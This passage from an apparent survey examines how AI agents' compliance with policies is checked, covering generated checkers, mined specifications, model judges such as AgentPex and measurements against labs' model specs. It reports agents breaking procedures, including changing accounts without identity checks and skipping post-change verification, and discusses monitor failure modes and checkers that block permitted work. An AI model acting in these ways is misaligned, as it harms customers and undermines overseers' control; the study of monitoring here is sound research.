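Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two checkers agree on 90% of the attempts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one.

Veritas gives OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, a list of the evidence the checker will receive, a searchable library of rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checkers. The table shows their effect on 58 tasks from τ²-bench.

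| Version | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.787 |
| Without the list of evidence | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| OpenCode alone | 0.563 |

The library helps with missing rules. In one task, a plain coding agent wrote a checker that rejected a correct booking with one free bag. The library contained the relevant rule, which ties the baggage allowance to membership. But the library's airline and banking rules come from τ²-bench itself, either from other tasks or from its policy documents. A company without such a collection might gain less.

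Without the writing principles, the agent used the extra information to add more requirements, and its checkers rejected more correct work. The problem was worse on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, where Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, or about 15 of 33. An airline that used such a checker to decide which of its agent's actions to allow would block much legitimate work.

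Checkers written by people more often have the opposite fault of accepting wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues removed such cases before using the official verdicts as the standard, but some may remain. A generated checker that correctly rejected one of these solutions would lose points. The usual τ²-bench score ignores the order of events, so high agreement with it is not evidence that a checker would detect a breach of R1.

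### Rules learned from code and runs

Before language models could write rules, researchers tried to mine them by looking for patterns that recur in programs or their traces and treating those patterns as requirements. The largest early test of mined rules was *How Good Are the Specs?* by Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016). They used JavaMOP to check 182 hand-written and 17 mined rules about Java's standard library while running the tests of 200 open-source projects.

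The team inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and a sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. False alarms made up 82.8% of the first group and 97.9% of the second. With the hand-written rules, an engineer would have to read about 5 false alarms for every real problem, compared with about 46 for the mined rules. The rules still had some value, because the team reported 95 bugs and developers had fixed 74 of them by the time the study appeared.

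A reasonable requirement can cause false alarms. For example, a typical Java rule requires a program going through a list to check that another item exists before fetching it. A program that has already checked the list's length can safely skip this step, but doing so still breaks the rule.

PInfer, a tool for the P language, learns likely specifications from recorded events. This kind of learning cannot by itself distinguish required behavior from behavior that is merely common. If an airline's agent happened to look up every booking before cancelling it, the software might propose that as a rule, although neither R1 nor R2 requires it. If the agent skipped the confirmation in a few recorded runs, software that keeps only patterns without exceptions would discard R1. LogScope avoided the second problem by learning only from approved runs.

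### Testing a specification before using it

Several inexpensive tests can expose a faulty specification before a monitor enforces it.

| Test | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and logic solver | invalid syntax, and rules that are always true or impossible to satisfy | wrong meanings and wrong events |
| Example traces with known verdicts | wrong meanings and wrong events | errors that don't affect the examples |
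| Known-good runs | rules that are too strict | rules that are too lax |
| Deliberate faults | rules that are too lax, trivial or missing | faults that nobody thought of |
| Human review | missing rules and wrong readings of the policy | small slips in a long formula |

Known-good runs are probably the best first test of a generated checker, because the most common fault in Veritas was excessive strictness. Running each Terminal-Bench checker on the reference solution would have exposed more than half of them as faulty. For a new task, someone must first produce a correct solution, but one is enough to begin with.

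Known-good runs cannot reveal a rule that never fires, because such a rule accepts every run. To find one, a tester can introduce an error into a correct run. Removing the confirmation from "look up, confirm, cancel, look up" should trigger R1, and removing the last look-up should trigger R2. Zhang and colleagues built some of their test cases this way, for example by leaving out an agent's last change to the database.

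They also applied the idea to the official checkers, deleting one check at a time and looking for a test case whose verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the test cases never exercise that check, and a mistake in it would go unnoticed. Counting how often a rule's condition is true in real logs also helps. A solver will accept a rule about a tool called `cancel_booking` even if the airline's tool has a different name and the condition will never be true.

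Human review is the only one of these tests that can compare the rules with what the airline wants, but few airline managers can read temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and also considers a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. The model that wrote the formula may repeat its misunderstanding in the explanation, so it is often better to ask the manager about a concrete trace. For the ambiguous policy about look-ups, a program could search for a short trace that one formula allows and the other forbids, such as "confirm, look up, cancel", and the manager would only have to say whether an agent may do that.

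## Informal rules checked by language models

Some rules are hard to check formally because nobody can define their basic terms. For example, τ²-bench forbids its airline agent from making subjective recommendations or comments. This rule is easy to write in temporal logic, as G ¬subjective, but a program must then decide whether each message is subjective. "This flight is cheaper" states a fact, "this flight is nicer" is an opinion, and "this flight suits you better" could be either, depending on what the customer asked for. A list of forbidden words can't reliably separate these cases.

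The usual way to check an informal rule is with a model judge, a language model that reads the rule and the trace and decides whether the trace complies. The judge does not need a formal version of the rule, but its verdict is not a proof and may change if it checks the same trace again.

### How AgentPex scores a trace

AgentPex, a tool from Microsoft Research, applies model judges to whole traces. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe how it works:

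1. It converts the trace to a standard format containing the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools and all the messages.
2. A language model extracts rules from the instructions and tool descriptions. It may include only rules that the text states explicitly. For the airline, it found 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order and combination of steps.
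3. From the customer's request, the model also predicts the tool calls the agent should make and the final state of the database.
4. Seven judges each compare the trace with one group of rules or predictions and give a score from 0 to 100. All seven are the same model, GPT-5 mini, with different prompts.
5. AgentPex combines the scores.

| Judge | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Output | wording, format, refusals and requests for confirmation | 3 (critical) |
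| Predicted plan | whether the agent made the expected tool calls | 3 (critical) |
| Transitions | the order of steps, and steps that must not occur together | 2 |
| Arguments | whether tool calls have valid arguments | 2 |
| Final state | whether the run reached the predicted result | 1, or 3 if the outcome is wrong |
| Grounding of arguments | whether the values in tool calls come from the conversation | not stated |
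| Forbidden sequences | pairs of tool calls that the instructions prohibit | not stated |

The combined score is

S = min( lowest critical score, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ ),

where Sᵢ is a judge's score and wᵢ its weight. Suppose two critical judges give 60 and 100 and the transition judge gives 100. The weighted average is 85, but the cap reduces the result to 60, so good scores elsewhere cannot hide a critical failure.

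In the main example, a customer called Sophia has seven reservations and thinks she booked some by mistake. The agent finds the overlapping flights and cancels two of them at her request. The database ends up correct and τ²-bench gives the run full marks, but AgentPex gives it 85.

The output judge found four minor style faults, including the remark that Sophia's itinerary "now makes more sense", and gave 85. This judge is critical, so its score became the cap. The transition judge found four messages that contained both text for the customer and a tool call, which the instructions forbid. R2 would also require the agent to look up the reservations after cancelling them, which it didn't do. But that step came from the plan AgentPex had predicted, so it may not be part of the airline's policy. It is also debatable whether the remark about the itinerary was a fault, since the agent had just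 removed the overlapping flights.

The cap applies only to failures in the critical groups. Rules about order, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account, belong to the transition group. If the two unstated weights are both 1, a run with a transition score of 0 and full marks elsewhere gets 1,100/13, or about 85. An agent that changed a stranger's account could then score the same as one that made a few tactless remarks, unless another judge noticed the fault.

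### Procedural faults in successful runs

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench's airline, shop and telephone domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 140 of them, GPT-4.1 144 and o4-mini 140. Claude broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of its 58 traces that received full marks from τ²-bench.

This is probably less serious than it sounds, because 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude traces consisted of sending text and a tool call together, which breaks the instructions but seldom harms the customer. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many successful traces would still be faulty if these violations were excluded. Xiao and colleagues had found the same behavior in Claude 3.7 using a formal rule.

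The detailed results are more useful than the 83%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a check after making a change 30 times, and 11 times it did arithmetic itself when it should have called the calculator tool. GPT-4.1 sent text and a tool call together only 29 times, and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check seven times, which a bank would care about much more than hundreds of unnecessary messages. The overall scores hardly reflect this difference, averaging 57.6 for Claude, 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 62.9 for o4-mini.

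All three agents are old models from 2024 and 2025, so these counts are weak evidence of how often current agents break rules. The method does not depend on which agent is checked.

### How well the judge's flags held up

People checked 15 of the output judge's verdicts in the telephone domain by hand. Thirteen of the verdicts reported a violation, and the reviewers found none of those 13 to be false. They also compared ten extracted rules with the instructions. Nine were fully supported by the text, and the tenth left out a condition. The extracted rules covered nine of ten passages sampled from the instructions.

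The reviewers found no false flags among 13, but the true share of flags that are false could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts before forming their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The sample contained only two "compliant" verdicts, so it provides almost no evidence about how many violations the judge misses.

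Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the output score predicts failure at the task. Failed runs scored 56.9 on average and successful ones 70.2. The ROC-AUC was 0.68, so a randomly chosen failed run has a 68% chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen successful one, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 65, the score flagged 48% of the failed runs. Perfect prediction is not expected, because an agent can be polite and still fail the task, or be rude and succeed. The ROC-AUC shows that the score contains some information about success, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

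AgentPex can also count one fault more than once. The ban on combining text with a tool call is a rule about steps, but the model that extracts the rules may also list it as a rule about format, and then two judges deduct points for the same message. An invented argument can lower the scores for arguments, plan and final state. Sharma and colleagues suggest merging duplicate rules and tracing related faults to a common cause. They ran each judge only once per trace, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

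### A judge and a formal check on the same traces

Elkoussy and Perez, whose AgentLTL trial compared warnings with ending the run, also compared a model judge with a formal rule. Three language models answered 160 questions about 16 Python projects, each asking which file defines a certain function or class. The models could list directories and read files. The formal rule requires every name in the answer to come from a file the agent has read:

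∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

ent(a) is the set of file paths, functions and other code names in the answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those the agent encountered by reading files in the trace τ. An answer that satisfies the rule is called grounded. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the question, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. It judged each trace five times, and the majority verdict counted.

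The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of the 1,917 traces, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. The full table, calculated from these three percentages, shows rounded counts per 1,000 traces.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 25 | 184 | 209 |
| Rule: not grounded | 39 | 752 | 791 |
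| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the agreement comes from traces where the rule and the judge both reject the answer. Two checkers with these acceptance rates would agree by chance on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or 75.4% of traces. So κ is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. A program that rejected every answer would have agreed with the rule on 79.1% of traces, slightly more than the judge's 77.6%.

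The table doesn't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient. Of the 64 answers the judge accepted, 39 failed the formal rule. If the judge treated grounding as necessary, that number would be close to zero.

The two checkers probably give different results because the judge's prompt allows evidence from any tool result, while the rule counts only files the agent has read. An agent that saw the right path in a directory listing but never opened the file could therefore pass the judge's check and fail the rule.

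The rule also accepts some answers that a judge might not. If an agent reads the wrong file and names it as the answer, the path is grounded even though the answer is false. A refusal passes because it contains no names. When the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, was prompted to refuse if it lacked evidence, refusals made up 91.7% of its grounded answers. The rule also rejects a long answer for a single unmatched name. It rejected one answer in which 53 of the 76 names were grounded, so some answers may be marked ungrounded only because they are wordy.

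The low κ is evidence that the two methods are not interchangeable, but it does not show which is more accurate, because nobody labelled these traces by hand.

A low κ can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three judges to find contradictions in privacy policies, and their joint κ was 0.48 on one collection and 0.57 on another. Only about 11% of cases were contradictions, which raises the agreement expected by chance and lowers κ. But the judges also differed in strictness. On the first collection, Google's model flagged 6.5% of cases, Anthropic's 13.0% and OpenAI's 16.4%. Anyone who reports agreement should also report how often each judge finds a violation.

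### Agreement with people

MAST, a 2025 study that sorts failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types, reports more favourable figures. Human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.88, and a model judge agreed with them at 0.77. The annotators had developed the definitions by repeatedly comparing their labels, so agreement would probably be lower among people applying an unfamiliar airline policy.

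Later results are less encouraging. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models labelled errors in complete records of debates between agents. They sometimes identified the broad category but were unreliable on the detailed labels. They had the most trouble attributing a failure to a particular turn or deciding whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake. In an example from *MAESTRO* (2026), two judges explained the same failure differently. The agent had replied that its tools could not find a politician's country, and one judge classified this as an empty answer while the other classified it as a wrong fact.

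People also find these judgments difficult. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged the grounding of agents' messages in multi-agent traces, and their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that experts disagree about which step caused a failure, and that a language model's repeated answers vary in much the same way. A model can hardly be expected to match human verdicts when people disagree with each other, so studies of model judges should report agreement between people as a baseline.

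### Laboratories' documents for their own models

AI laboratories publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The Model Spec's rules are written in English, and many depend on words like "objective" or "harm", although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework". Compliance is therefore measured mostly by language models acting as judges.

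Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed in *SpecEval* that a laboratory's model should, at a minimum, satisfy the laboratory's own written rules when the same model is the judge. They split three laboratories' rules into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each. A judge then used examples of good and bad responses to decide whether each response complied with the statement. Compliance rates were 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, whose rules were written for an earlier research chatbot called Sparrow.

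These rates can't be used to rank the laboratories, because each model was checked against a different document by a different judge. The prompts were also deliberately chosen to include some that GPT-4.1 had handled well and some it had handled badly, so they are not typical of what users ask.

One low score came from the wording of a rule. The Model Spec tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and say that it lacks expertise. Several models gave CPR instructions in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the letter of the rule over its spirit. But the judges applied the text as written, and a formal monitor built from the same sentence would have produced the same wrong result, so the remedy is to rewrite the sentence.

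### When judges read the same text differently

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems systematically. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as doing what a user asks and giving honest business advice. Three judges, given the complete Model Spec, then classified 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

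Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and the κ for all three was 0.42. The closest pair, o3 and Gemini, agreed on 76.8%, almost the same rate as the judge and the formal rule in AgentLTL's test. Their agreement is much better evidence than the agreement in that test, because they each flagged about a third of the responses and would have agreed on only about 54% by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.5.

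Zhang and colleagues read examples of the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text, not from carelessness. In one example, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The judge o3 found no false statements and accepted the response, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission a breach of the rule on factual accuracy. The document does not specify whether leaving out a fact counts as inaccuracy.

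The results therefore depend heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when judged by majority vote, and in 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough. These requests were chosen to be difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

More recent judges still disagree for the same reason. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed written definitions of harmful content and had them label real conversations. In most of the remaining disagreements that people checked by hand, the models cited different provisions, all of which were in the definitions. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which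 the definitions did not specify. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, made simpler mistakes. It was too strict in 93% of its disagreements with Opus, for example because it reacted to a keyword and ignored the exceptions that followed.

A rule's ambiguity can also be measured before anyone tests a model. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines it as the disagreement that would arise when different people classify concrete actions under the rule. This is more useful than asking whether a sentence sounds vague, because a vague rule like "be reasonable about refunds" may cause no disputes if every actual case is obvious. "Confirm before cancelling" sounds clearer, but people will disagree about how it applies whenever a customer writes "yes, cancel both".

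Another test doesn't need human labels or agreement between judges. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on individual rules with its verdict on the whole set. If the judge finds one rule violated, it should also find the set violated. If it finds no violation but is unsure about one rule, it should be unsure about the set. A judge that fails this test has made at least one error, and the test can show this even for documents like the Model Spec, where nobody can supply a definitive answer. Passing is weaker evidence about whether the verdicts are correct, because they can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

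### Newer measurements of compliance

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, applied the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution both to the models they were written for and to others. They extracted rules from these and nine other documents, and kept those that a model could obey or break in a single response. For each rule they wrote four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

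On the strictest rules in its own laboratory's document, GPT-4o committed violations on 58 of 160 prompts (36%), Claude Haiku 4.5 on none of 88, and a Claude Sonnet model on 3 of 87. If a rule counts as broken when any of its four prompts led to a violation, GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the rules and Sonnet 9.1%. AgentLTL's compliance score also varies considerably with the unit of counting.

Part of the gap comes from the documents. The Claude models broke the Model Spec's strict rules on 19–20% of the prompts that tested them, so that document seems harder to satisfy. The GPT-4o version was also sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec in the test, so its developers cannot have trained it on that text. On a smaller set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 still had a violation rate of 31.7%, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the Claude models.

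Rhodes and Singer then had two other judges reassess some of the stored answers. The table gives the share of violations of the strict rules in each model's own document.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% |

One model's overall compliance score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking barely changed, and the only models that swapped places had scores 0.02 apart. A judge is therefore more reliable for comparing two agents than for establishing that an agent complies 90% of the time. Rhodes and Singer found little sign that the Anthropic judge favoured Anthropic's models.

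The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high. The extraction step tended to drop qualifications, so behaviour that the original text allowed as an exception could be counted as a violation. If an airline's rule were "get a confirmation before cancelling, except for duplicates", an agent that correctly cancelled a duplicate without confirmation might be marked as breaking it. Only one expert checked the extracted rules, on a sample of 60.

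Single prompts also miss faults that develop during a conversation. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* therefore splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, and tests models against them under pressure over several turns. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's own tests in March, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how well their models comply and how they ensure compliance. Because judges differ, such a report would be hard to interpret unless it named the judge and included results from at least one other.

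### Dividing the rules between judges and monitors

Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that a program can check from those that require interpreting meaning. In their results, 449 cases of text combined with a tool call made up 62% of the violations in the Claude traces, and a few lines of code could have found them all without a judge.

| Rule | Suitable checker |
|---|---|
| Never send text and a tool call together | formal monitor |
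| Look up every cancelled booking afterwards (R2) | formal monitor |
| Use only identifiers that appeared earlier in the trace | formal monitor |
| Never cancel a booking before the user has confirmed it (R1) | judge for the confirmation, monitor for the order |
| Use the calculator tool for all arithmetic | judge to find arithmetic in the text, monitor for the tool call |
| Give no subjective comments | judge |
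| Prevent imminent harm without overstepping | judge, with human review of disputed cases |

For a mixed rule such as R1, a judge can identify which bookings each of the user's messages confirms and pass the result to the one-bit monitor, much as TemporalGuard turns messages into propositions. When Sophia names two reservations and asks the agent to cancel them, the judge should record a confirmation for both. The judge does not have to track a long conversation or work out the order of events, tasks that models did poorly on when they labelled whole traces. People can also measure its accuracy by labelling only a few hundred messages.

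The formal part doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly finds a confirmation in 2% of messages and its errors are independent, it will do so at least once in about 13% of conversations with seven user messages. The monitor would then allow the booking to be cancelled without confirmation. If the judge overlooks a real confirmation, the monitor raises a false alarm. For an irreversible action, it may be better to replace the judge with a button the customer presses, which creates an event that needs no interpretation.

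When only a judge can check a rule, the consequences of its verdict should depend on how reliable the verdict is. Some false alarms are acceptable when a judge reviews finished conversations, because a person can dismiss them. A judge that blocks actions must be more reliable, because its false alarms can stop permitted work, as when a language-model checker in the SOPBench trial stopped most of the permitted tasks. Checking a trace with AgentPex takes about nine model calls and 139 seconds and costs roughly two cents. That is cheap enough to check every conversation overnight but far too slow when a customer is waiting for a reply.
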